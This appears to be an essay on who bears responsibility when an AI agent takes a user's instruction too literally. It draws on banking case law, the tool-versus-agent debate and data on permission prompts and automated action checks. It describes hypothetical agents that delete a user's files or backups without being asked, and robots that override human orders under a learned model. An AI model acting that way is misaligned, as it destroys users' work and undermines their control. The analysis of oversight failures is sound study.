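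Leggatt, with whom the other four agreed, started from the contract. A bank has a strict duty to promptly make the payments its customer authorises, and whether those payments are wise is not its concern. It bears the cost if it pays without authority, and it breaks the contract if it refuses a valid instruction. He cited a New Zealand bank that held back a payment because it believed, perhaps reasonably, that paying would help someone commit a breach of trust. There was no evidence of any such breach, so the bank had no defence when the customer sued.

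A bank must also use reasonable care and skill, but only where the contract leaves it some latitude, such as when it has to choose how to transfer the money or work out what an unclear instruction means. Leggatt concludes at paragraph 63 of the judgment that if a payment order is valid and clear and leaves no room for interpretation or choice, the "duty of care does not apply." The bank owes care in carrying out the order, so this duty cannot be a reason for disobeying it.

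Mrs Philipp's best precedents were a line of cases named after *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, decided in 1988. In these cases, someone with power to sign for an account, typically a company director, used it to steal from the account holder. Courts held that a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect this must make inquiries before it pays. Leggatt kept that duty on different grounds. Customers don't authorise their agents to steal from them, so the bank has to check whether the instruction is really the customer's. This reasoning didn't help Mrs Philipp, because she had given her instruction herself, in person at the branch.

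Her lawyers also argued that she had "really intended" to move the money somewhere safe. Leggatt thought this confused doing something without really intending it with intending it only because of a false belief. In the second case the intention is real, even if it rests on somebody else's lie.

He left the question of who should bear such losses to Parliament, which had just passed a law requiring banks to reimburse some victims. Under the planned scheme, the sending and receiving banks would normally split the cost equally. It covered only payments over Britain's Faster Payments system, so it excluded international transfers like the Philipps'. The part of the claim about the bank's delay in trying to recall the money survived. She reported the fraud on 27 March, and Barclays made no attempt until 31 May, though the judge who first heard the case doubted that a faster attempt would have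 recovered anything.

### Why being able to object does not create a duty to object

For the purposes of the appeal, the justices had to assume that the bank had good grounds for suspicion. Barclays had a fraud department and spoke to the customer by phone before each payment. Its standard terms allowed it to decline a payment that it reasonably thought was connected to fraud, including money obtained by deception, and it used that term to stop the third transfer. Leggatt held that this right did not create a duty to refuse payments.

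So a developer can cite *Philipp* against the argument that it is liable for letting a model follow an instruction because the model could have guessed that the user would regret it. On this view, a duty to intervene has to come from something other than the ability to do so, such as a contract, a statute or a gap in the instruction. One practical reason for this view is that a bank with a duty to second-guess its customers would have to refuse or delay some payments that they wanted. Another customer who insists on an urgent transfer to Dubai may really have a contract to lose. Whether ability creates a moral duty is a separate question, which the court did not need to consider.

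Still, *Philipp* doesn't settle the case of the emptied desktop. Barclays did what Mrs Philipp said and also what she meant, and she was mistaken about the reason for the payment. A system that complies literally does what the user said but not what they meant. A user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses a thesis never intended to delete it, which puts the case on the other side of Leggatt's distinction. One who says "permanently delete everything on my desktop", forgetting that the thesis is there, is much closer to Mrs Philipp. That user did intend the deletion, because of a false belief about what was on the desktop.

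Payment orders also leave the bank unusually little to decide, because they state an amount, an account and a recipient. But an instruction such as "Clean up my desktop" leaves open which files to touch, what to do with them and whether the user can get them back. If a duty of care applies wherever an instruction leaves a choice, it would cover most of what an AI agent does.

*Philipp* also concerns the default terms of English banking contracts, and Leggatt said that a bank and its customer could agree to different ones. A developer could similarly promise in its terms that its product will question any instruction that looks like a mistake, although it is hard to see why a developer would choose to do so.

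### Evident mistakes

A duty to query arises when the instruction itself appears to contain a mistake. The New York canopy case did not rule out such a duty when a customer's plans are obviously defective. Banks have a similar duty, despite *Philipp*.

In *Hilton v Westminster Bank* (1926), which Leggatt discusses, a customer sent a telegram telling his bank not to pay a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid. The Court of Appeal held that the details should have made the bank suspect a slip and ask him which cheque he meant. The House of Lords did not question the duty, but it reversed the decision because it did not think the bank had been careless. Judges who agreed on the rule could disagree about whether one wrong number among correct details was enough of a clue.

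An Australian judge went further in *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales* (1978), pointing out that sometimes nobody would reasonably expect a person to comply "literally" with an order. If a carrier has orders to leave goods on a factory's loading platform and finds the factory on fire, putting them there would be absurd. In another of his examples, a paymaster is told to take the week's wages to an office and learns on the way that armed robbers have occupied it. Neither order contains an exception for these events, but only because nobody thought to write one.

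His test for banks was whether a reasonable banker would know that the customers would not want the order carried out if they knew what the bank knew. Leggatt declined to say whether this was correct, since the court had not heard full argument on it, but he noted that it presupposes the bank knows something the customer does not. Mrs Philipp knew the size of the payments, where they were going and that she had never dealt with the companies. Until the police rang, Barclays had no material information that she lacked. Leggatt thought that if reliable information from the police had come before a payment, it might have been right for the bank to hold the payment while it told her and checked whether she still wanted to go ahead.

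This is probably the most useful test for AI agents that act on clear instructions. An agent that lists the contents of a folder before deleting them may see a thesis that the user edited an hour ago. The user knows the thesis exists but may not remember that it is in this folder. A developer would say that people are presumed to know what is on their own desktops, but that reply seems weaker when the agent is deleting 4,000 files than when it is deleting three.

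If the agent does have reason to think that the user has overlooked something, the remedy in Leggatt's example is modest. The bank pauses and asks. It does not send the money to an account that it considers safer. Older authorities were severe about agents who substituted their own plan. Chest of Books' *The Rights And Obligations Of Principal And Agent As To Each Other*, from an old legal treatise, quotes an American judge who held that no motive "however honestly entertained, or however wisely adopted" could excuse a breach of instructions. (A principal who accepted the benefit of the breach lost the right to complain.)

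Agents could depart from their orders in an emergency. According to Chest of Books' *Extent Of Agent's Authority Part 5*, an agent with orders to sell at a certain price could sell perishable goods for less to prevent a greater loss, and a ship's master in great need could sell the cargo. These people were often weeks away from anyone they could ask. An AI agent that deletes backups because the disk is nearly full can claim an emergency only if nobody was available to ask and nothing less drastic would have worked.

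### Where the comparison with AI fails

Take the desktop again, with a human assistant. If the owner clearly orders everything erased and there is no sign of a mistake, the assistant should do it, and the owner bears the loss. An order to "clean up" is unclear, so the assistant should ask what it means if the context doesn't settle it. If asking is impossible and the assistant acts in good faith on a reasonable interpretation, the owner still bears the loss. If the order is to erase "the empty folder" but the only folder on the desktop contains a thesis, the case looks like the misnumbered cheque, and the assistant should check before deleting anything.

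A principal can sue a human agent who mishandles an instruction. In the US Supreme Court's *Bell v. Cunningham* (1830), a merchant firm recovered its direct losses from agents who had broken its orders. An AI agent has no money and owes no legal duties. It also isn't an agent under the *Restatement*'s definition, which requires two persons who both consent. Showing that an AI agent misread an instruction that any competent assistant would have understood therefore doesn't establish who must pay. Even under a proposal to judge AI systems by the standard for independent contractors, someone else would have to pay.

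The bank is a better comparison than the assistant. Barclays acts through staff and computers, but the bank itself owed Mrs Philipp duties because it had agreed to carry out her instructions. A user might argue that a company selling access to an AI agent has agreed to something similar. Leggatt notes that British law implies a duty of reasonable care and skill into contracts for services supplied in the course of a business. The company would reply that it supplied software, which the user operated. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop at home may have no such contract with anyone.

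It is also unclear whose knowledge would count. The rules for human agents depend heavily on what the agent knew, such as the meaning the principal gave to a word, the fire at the factory, or the call from the police. An AI agent may have opened the thesis a second before deleting it, while no employee of the developer ever saw the file. If only the employees' knowledge counts, the developer will almost never have had a reason to ask. If everything the model reads counts as the developer's knowledge, the developer would have a duty of inquiry far wider than any bank clerk's, covering every file the model opens on any customer's computer.

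## Does it matter whether the system advises or acts?

It matters because a person who reads a plan before it is carried out can reject it. If the agent had shown the user a list of the files it was about to delete, including the thesis, and the user had approved it, they would have much less to complain about. How much less depends on whether the user could understand the list and had a realistic chance of noticing the thesis.

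### Karnofsky's two steps

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied how to give very capable AI safe goals. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

Tools and agents both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would maximise some parameter. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. An agent carries out the best action itself. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore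 it. A self-driving car using the same scores would start driving the best route.

Karnofsky was mainly concerned with safety, but the distinction between tools and agents also affects responsibility. Literal compliance usually arises in the first step, when the system turns "clean up my desktop" into a quantity, P, that it can maximise. If P is the number of files removed, the best action is to delete everything, whether the system is a tool or an agent. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. But a tool would then display "delete all 214 files", and the user could notice that their thesis was among them and say no. A user who noticed it and still approved the deletion would share responsibility for the loss.

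The user would not take over all of the responsibility, because somebody else chose P. Product law treats a careless user of an ordinary tool similarly, usually by reducing the award. Karnofsky also placed a burden on anyone who gives a system the power to act. He wrote that, according to conventional wisdom, this is extremely dangerous until one is very sure that the computer will help and not harm. In his view, a programmer who released a very capable agent to get ahead of rivals would be deliberately ignoring that wisdom.

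### Advice that the reader cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that advice can be dangerous in ways its reader cannot see. The chess computer Deep Blue may recommend a pawn move to avoid losing the game, but the explanation is a tree of billions of possible moves. Similarly, an AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, and humans might be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

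This is only partly right as a claim about responsibility. Someone who can't follow the system's reasoning has agreed to trust the system, which is less than agreeing to the plan, and can hardly be blamed for a flaw that no reader could have found. But people can often test advice even when they can't follow the reasoning behind it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) describes a tool that picks out promising drugs, which doctors then test in medical trials. A doctor who skipped the trials could not put all the blame on the tool. Someone unsure about a list of files to delete can run an even easier test by moving them to the trash for a month.

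Yudkowsky's other example, which he took from a forum commenter, is literal compliance by a system that only gives advice. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease most cheaply. The system replies that the patient will die soon and unavoidably, and the patient, in despair, commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A comment in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* explains that the system was searching for a technically correct and cheap answer, and did not count the suicide as a success. Its builders might have thought that search reasonable because they believed a system that "only gives answers" must be safe. Although the patient understood the whole answer and made the final decision, it would be perverse to hold the patient responsible, because reading the answer caused the harm.

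More ordinary failures come from the tool's summary of its plan. Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, pointed out in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that the steps of an efficient plan are unlikely to reveal its worst effect. They will be instructions such as funding a certain lab, emailing a certain politician or typing a certain series of commands. The person choosing a plan has to depend on the summary, and Armstrong thought that writing a good one was "nearly the entirety of the problem". He was worried about a superintelligent system, but the point also applies to a tool that tidies a desktop. "Frees 3 GB and leaves a tidy desktop" could accurately describe deleting everything. A user who accepts that summary has approved the effects it lists, and the developer is the better candidate for blame over those it leaves out.

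Even a system that only gives advice, such as Google Maps, can cause harm that no user could detect from its output. Branwen notes that navigation apps change the traffic they report on, because so many drivers follow them, and that people regularly accuse the apps of making congestion worse. Each driver can judge a route, but only the company running the app can see what happens when thousands of others receive the same advice.

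### Why developers built agents anyway

Branwen mainly argues that agents will outcompete tools, because people want to reach their destination more than they want good advice about the route. Requiring a human to approve each step also limits the speed of the whole process. If checking takes a share *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can raise output by a factor of at most 1/*h*, so output can at most double when checking takes half the time.

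Over time, the human may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. According to Branwen, by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

This explains why a developer would remove an approval step, but does not excuse doing so. Commercial pressure is no defence if the step's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and a company that sells agents because customers prefer them has made a design choice. The chess example is more useful to developers. If people are bad enough at deciding what to approve, removing them from the loop may be the careful choice, and a developer with evidence of this would have a respectable answer to a claim that its design was defective.

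Yudkowsky made the related point that most ordinary software acts without asking anyone. A car adjusts its fuel mix without waiting for the driver to agree, and no one thinks the driver is responsible for the mix. Software that acts without asking therefore tends to leave more of the responsibility with its maker.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives two reasons to expect agents: AI companies want them because users do, and engineers could not reliably produce docile tools even if they tried, since training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven. Neither reason would do much to excuse a developer, because the first makes agency a deliberate choice and the second makes it foreseeable to a developer who knows that training has this effect.

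### How the predictions turned out

Karnofsky had also made a forecast about general AI, arguing that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how it would work. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), a forum post from April of that year, gave him some credit for an early forecast that resembled the chatbots of the time, but considered Branwen to be winning because developers were rushing to turn those chatbots into agents. One commenter called both sides "fairly wrong", since the systems were more general than the tool camp had expected but hardly agents at all. Another expected agents by default, and promised to admit a serious error if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete in five years, unable to take a long series of actions without a human.

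The evaluation group METR compares agents by their time horizon, which is based on how long a task they can complete. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and that a November update found some abilities still growing exponentially. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

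*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long an agent can run unattended, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the horizons' doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,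 argues that horizons on real work are far shorter, citing OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI.

The time a user would need to check the work matters for responsibility. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing, a 16-hour task needs more than an hour and a half of review, and at a success rate of one in two, the user cannot assume the work is correct. The models are also weaker on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful. Working out what someone meant by "clean up" is closer to the judgement needed to design an evaluation than to fixing a bug.

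Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating an action from executing it. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run commands on a laptop. Armstrong later argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool's best plan would often be to put the tool itself to work, since it is its owner's most capable resource. Today's coding agents do roughly this whenever they propose a command and offer to run it. Such a system is a tool in Karnofsky's sense until the user clicks "approve", when it becomes an agent.

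### A range with no obvious boundary

Systems therefore differ in how much they do between one human decision and the next. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million actions by agents built on its models. The scale ran from 1 to 10, with low scores for agents that seemed to be following explicit instructions and high scores for those that seemed to be operating independently. Booking a restaurant or making a small change to code scored 3 to 4. Entering models in data science competitions scored above 6, and trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7.

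Claude also rated how much harm each action could do, and this score often differed from the autonomy score. Routine checks that a computer system was running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records, which is close to what a tool does, averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These are a model's estimates from single actions without context, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Still, they suggest that a rule making the developer responsible above some level of autonomy would often apply to the wrong cases. An agent that tidies a folder every night without asking may be harmless if it only moves files, while one that asks before every action can still destroy a thesis if it describes a click badly and the user approves it.

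### What a click on "approve" transfers

Yudkowsky admitted in 2012 that he had made little progress in specifying what is gained when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI. There is now a fair amount of evidence on this question, most of it about programmers. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions are presumably safe. But users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections must come from people who saw no danger and wanted a different feature, but they still show that users read plans.

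Anthropic also had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had answered 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own files may refuse more often. But the decline over a session is what one would expect from habit, and it fits Yan's simulation, in which participants clicked to approve most of the out-of-scope steps that went ahead.

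An approval therefore transfers less responsibility to the user than it appears to. When Barclays phoned Mrs Philipp before each payment, she knew the amount and recipient she was confirming. A user asked to approve a line of code at the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon may not know what the code does or that it differs from the previous 59 requests. A developer who has measured this can't treat the click as informed agreement. Similarly, the tyre maker in *Uniroyal* could foresee that mechanics would overlook its label.

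The click is not worthless either. If an agent asks only once in a session, and asks "Permanently delete thesis.docx, last edited an hour ago?", a user who says yes has little excuse. Approving a readable plan should count for more than approving a command, on the evidence of that 39%, but only for what the plan says. If the plan was to archive old files and the agent deleted them, the user's approval covers the archiving. (OpenAI's rules for its models use the term "scope of autonomy" for limits that the user and the agent agree on in advance.)

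### When nobody asks

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing its permission prompts. In the new default for most of its coding plans, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking permission for each step. Karnofsky had imagined something similar for a data-gathering tool, with programmers removing particular steps of human review once those steps had clearly proved reliable.

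The automated check blocked 937 of the testers' 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had let through, so asking a human as well would have raised the total to 943. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that the check is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it still missed 11%.

Those misses are harder to blame on the user, because nobody clicked to approve the action. The developer designed the check, decided how strict to make it and switched it on by default, so it took over a job that used to be the user's. The developer can still point to its advice that people should personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In a company, the deployer may be the one who chooses to use the mode. One of Anthropic's customers turned it on for all 550 of its employees, so an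 employee there who types "clean up" has not chosen to let the system act without asking.

Some users themselves choose to let the system act without asking permission. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Almost half have written a standing rule that allows some commands in advance. Most of those rules are much broader than they look. For instance, a rule that permits anything run with the programming language Python permits almost anything, because a Python program can also delete files. A professional programmer should know that, but a wedding photographer who accepted the rule to stop the interruptions may not.

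The practice becomes more common with experience. In data from before the new default, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

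That is plausible, but interrupting is a poor substitute for approval when the action takes a second and can't be undone. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People also supervise less when tasks are complex and plans are harder to follow. On Anthropic's wider platform, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

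A user who turns off every prompt after a clear warning has accepted a real risk, like the driver in *Daly* who did not wear his seat belt, and should expect to bear part of a loss that a prompt would probably have prevented. Judging by the testers' results, that part may be small. If the prompts came so often that work became impractical, the developer contributed to the user's choice to turn them off, just as the makers of the press in *Micallef* had to account for printers who would not stop it for every speck.

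The "run without asking" setting lets the agent work without confirming each step with the user, but it doesn't expand the task. Someone who switches off the prompts and says "clean up my desktop" has given up the chance to catch a misreading, but hasn't asked the agent to delete a thesis saved there.

### A system that only gives answers

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, still proposes building a tool, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with an explicit measure of uncertainty. The objection to such designs in Branwen's essay is that an agent should do at least as well, because it can always behave like a tool by declining to act, and it can also choose which data to collect and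 how long to think. The proposal partly avoids this objection because Bengio and colleagues would also use their system as a guardrail for other people's agents, estimating whether a proposed action would cause harm.

As a guardrail, the system would advise a machine, and no user would need to read the advice. Someone would still have to decide how likely a harm must be before the guardrail blocks the action. If a 2% chance that the user wants to keep the thesis is too low to stop the deletion, whoever chose that threshold is more responsible than a user who never saw it.

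## What changes when a system can tell what the user probably meant?

Unlike the delete script, a system that can tell what the user probably meant has alternatives to taking the words literally, and its developer can influence which one it chooses. This is the main reason for moving responsibility from the user to the developer, though it applies much better to some tasks than to others.

### The argument from ability

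The argument has four premises:

1. A harmful literal reading is excusable in a system that cannot distinguish what the words say from what the user meant.
2. A general AI system often can, or can at least tell that it is unsure.
3. Such a system can ask the user, or start with a step that is easy to undo, at little cost.
4. A system that could cheaply have avoided a harm and did not is at fault.

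If all four hold, a harmful literal reading is a fault in the system. To hold someone responsible who can pay or apologise, the argument also needs the claim that developers are responsible for faults in what they build.

The excuse for simple tools depends on the user having control. Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible only for what they can control. He says an operating manual transfers control of a machine from the manufacturer to the user by setting out what the machine will do. The manual can be implicit. Everyone knows how a candle works, so someone who burns the house down with one is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Similarly, the person who wrote the delete script knew what it would do. No manual could list everything a general agent might do when told to "clean up my desktop", so on this account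 its user has less control and less responsibility.

A developer may still be responsible when its system could not tell what the user probably meant. Otherwise, a developer could escape responsibility by building an agent that never looks inside a folder before emptying it. Product law avoids this problem by comparing a design with the reasonable alternatives, and the same comparison makes sense here. If a reasonable design would have noticed the thesis, the developer shouldn't be excused because this one could not.

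Experiments can measure how often models detect unclear instructions, but a model may have the information to work out what the user meant and still not use it. A rough test of whether an agent had that information would be to show the same model the same folder and ask whether this user would want the thesis deleted. If it reliably answers no, the agent had enough information. The tester should leave out the user's later complaint, because almost any intended meaning looks obvious after a loss.

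The premise about fault is the easiest to dispute, since the bank in *Philipp v Barclays* could have stopped the payments but had no duty to. The instruction in that case was clear, though. The law already expects banks and human agents to take care over unclear instructions, so the argument doesn't have to assume that ability alone creates a duty.

### An instruction as evidence of what someone wants

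Two papers from the University of California, Berkeley, describe mathematically how a machine could look past the wording of an instruction by treating what people say as evidence of what they want.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers instructions given as a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes and that a robot tries to maximise. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to favour dirt paths over grass. She pictures a world of dirt and grass, so her formula does not penalise lava. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive into lava.

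Their robot works backwards from the formula to Alice's reasons for choosing it. They assume that she was more likely to choose a formula the better it would work in the setting she had in mind:

P(stated formula | true wishes) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well the resulting behaviour would serve her true wishes in that setting, on average, and β is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of wishes, given the formula she wrote. On maps without lava, a formula with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as hers, so the lack of a penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The robot plans for the worst case across a range of wishes she might have, and goes round the lava.

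Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

The same reasoning works for the desktop. Suppose that 2% of users want everything deleted, even their recent documents. If the other 98% are picturing a desktop full of old downloads, both groups are equally likely to say "clean up my desktop", so the chance that a user who says it wants everything deleted is still 2%. Now suppose the instruction is "permanently delete everything, including my thesis". Perhaps half of the users who want everything deleted would say that, and one in a thousand of the others would say it by mistake. The chance that the user means it rises to about 91%. When a system treats words as evidence, explicit words can still outweigh a strong expectation.

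In simulations on maps that were 5% lava, this robot entered the lava much less often than a literal one. It struggled more when it had to rely on a classifier trained only on other kinds of terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, "like a giant pot of gold". A desktop agent with the same habit would leave behind every file that the user had not mentioned.

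The method also needs the user's true wishes, or something close to them, to be among the possibilities it considers. It assumes that a weighted sum can express those wishes and that designers make mistakes in one simple way. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, no longer assumes that the true wishes fit a weighted sum, but still assumes that the stated formula does. But people make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting what is in a folder, and a model of random slips may handle those badly.

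*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and may disobey them. The human knows what she wants but sometimes orders something else, though she is more likely to give a better order than a worse one. The robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and does whatever scores best on that estimate. Its "autonomy advantage" is the average value of what it does minus the average value of what she ordered.

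"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot that infers what a person wants from her orders never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless she always gives the best order. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, although it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what the human might care about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those things out of the model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. An agent that judged files only by size and age, for example, might override an order to keep an old photograph because its model leaves out sentimental value. Adding irrelevant things to the model was much less harmful.

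Their remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation) and checks whether, after hearing each order, it would have chosen the same action itself. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something and it should stay obedient. They conclude that robots should eventually judge when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" until then.

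That advice is from 2017 and concerns simulated robots with about ten features to consider. A current language model has learned far more about what people value, which probably makes omissions rarer but also harder to find by checking a list. The robots also couldn't ask questions, only obey or do something else, which makes disobedience look more necessary than it is for an agent that can ask, "Do you want to keep the thesis?"

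### When is a question worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that the literal reading is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. Acting on the literal reading has an expected loss of (1−p)L, so the system should ask when

(1−p)L > c

Suppose a system is 95% sure what the user meant, and a question costs the user $0.50 in time and annoyance. Asking is worthwhile once a mistake would cost more than $10, because a 5% chance of losing $10 is an expected loss of $0.50. The system should therefore ask if a mistake would cost $200, where the expected loss is $10, but act without asking if it would cost $2, where the expected loss is $0.10.

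This is Learned Hand's negligence formula with a question as the precaution. Under it, some literal misreadings are not faults. A system that correctly acts without asking at p = 0.95 will still be wrong about once in 20 times, and a $2 loss to the user in such a case is bad luck. When $5,000 is at stake, the system should ask unless it is more than 99.99% sure. Nobody should trust a model's confidence to that many decimal places, so in practice a system should nearly always ask before it destroys something valuable if the instruction leaves any room for doubt.

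Systems that estimate what a user wants are older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, asked the user if it was between that threshold and a higher one, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment if it was above both. The thresholds depended on the value of each outcome, so they changed with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted pop-up is worse for someone concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting.

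Horvitz let users set the thresholds. A user who tells an agent never to ask about anything worth less than $1,000 has taken on much of the risk below that figure.

The simple rule assumes that the answer settles what the user meant. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version, in which a question is worth the improvement it brings to the final decision, averaged over the possible answers. A question is worth nothing if every answer would lead to the same action. If the user replies "just tidy it", the agent has spent the 50 cents and learned little. Because an answer may leave the meaning unclear, (1−p)L is the most a question can be worth, assuming that the literal reading is also the system's best guess. If another reading is more likely, the system should compare asking with acting on that one.

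Their method lets a language model estimate the probabilities and then subtracts a penalty for asking. They tested it on four kinds of task, including one in which guessing an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A system that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure applies the same standard to guessing an animal and diagnosing a disease unless somebody adjusts the threshold, which is a poor policy if the system handles both holiday photos and tax returns.

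### Making a backup first

Often the system can act without asking and still protect the user. Suppose that moving files to the trash costs 1 cent, and that getting them back after a mistake costs $5 of the user's time (or the user gives up on a file worth less than that). With p still at 0.95, the expected costs are:

| Option | If a mistake costs $200 | If a mistake costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | $10.00 | $0.10 |
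| Ask first | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Move to the trash first | $0.26 | $0.11 |

For the valuable files, moving them to the trash is better than asking as long as the system is more than about 90% sure what the user meant. Below that, users would have to rescue files so often that asking is better. Horvitz similarly recommended "doing less" but getting it right. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing the day.

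Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, account for later corrections when calculating whether to ask a question. Their agent compares what it would learn from asking with what it would learn by acting and letting the user object. When users could easily correct an answer, it often calculated that asking first had no benefit. When it planned household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specially to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models simulated the users, so the result is little evidence of how much real users mind correcting a machine.

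A developer whose agent permanently deleted everything on a user's desktop therefore can't rely on the argument that users hate being asked, because the agent could have moved the files to the trash without asking. That argument is stronger for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or a payment. Keeping a backup can also cause harm. A company that tells an agent to erase a former customer's records may have a legal duty to delete every copy, and an agent that quietly keeps one makes things worse.

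### What a question really costs

Fifty cents is also too simple a price for a question, because it leaves out the delay to other questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies one person who supervises several agents. In its example, one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and another needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. While the supervisor answers one agent, the other has to wait.

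Agents can also look for an answer themselves. In Wang and colleagues' model, each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is. The first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. Eventually the agent should stop looking and ask the user. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the user can answer while it carries on.

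One paper proves that no policy that looks at each agent separately is always best. In simulations, its coordinated policy cut the total cost by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that theories of this kind all imply that the value of a question depends on when the agent asks it. For example, a question about the thesis has no value if the agent asks it after the thesis is gone.

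This spreads responsibility beyond the developer of any one agent, who may not know that a user has six others running, each with its own questions. A deployer that gives every employee seven agents knows this and can better decide which questions should reach the employee.

### Users who want to be taken literally

Some users don't want a system to interpret their commands. A programmer who chains 20 commands together needs each one to do the same thing every time, and can't rely on a command that sometimes guesses what they meant. Horvitz wrote during a debate between researchers who wanted software to act on users' behalf and others who wanted better tools for direct control. The second group had a point, because people can predict what a literal tool will do and plan around it.

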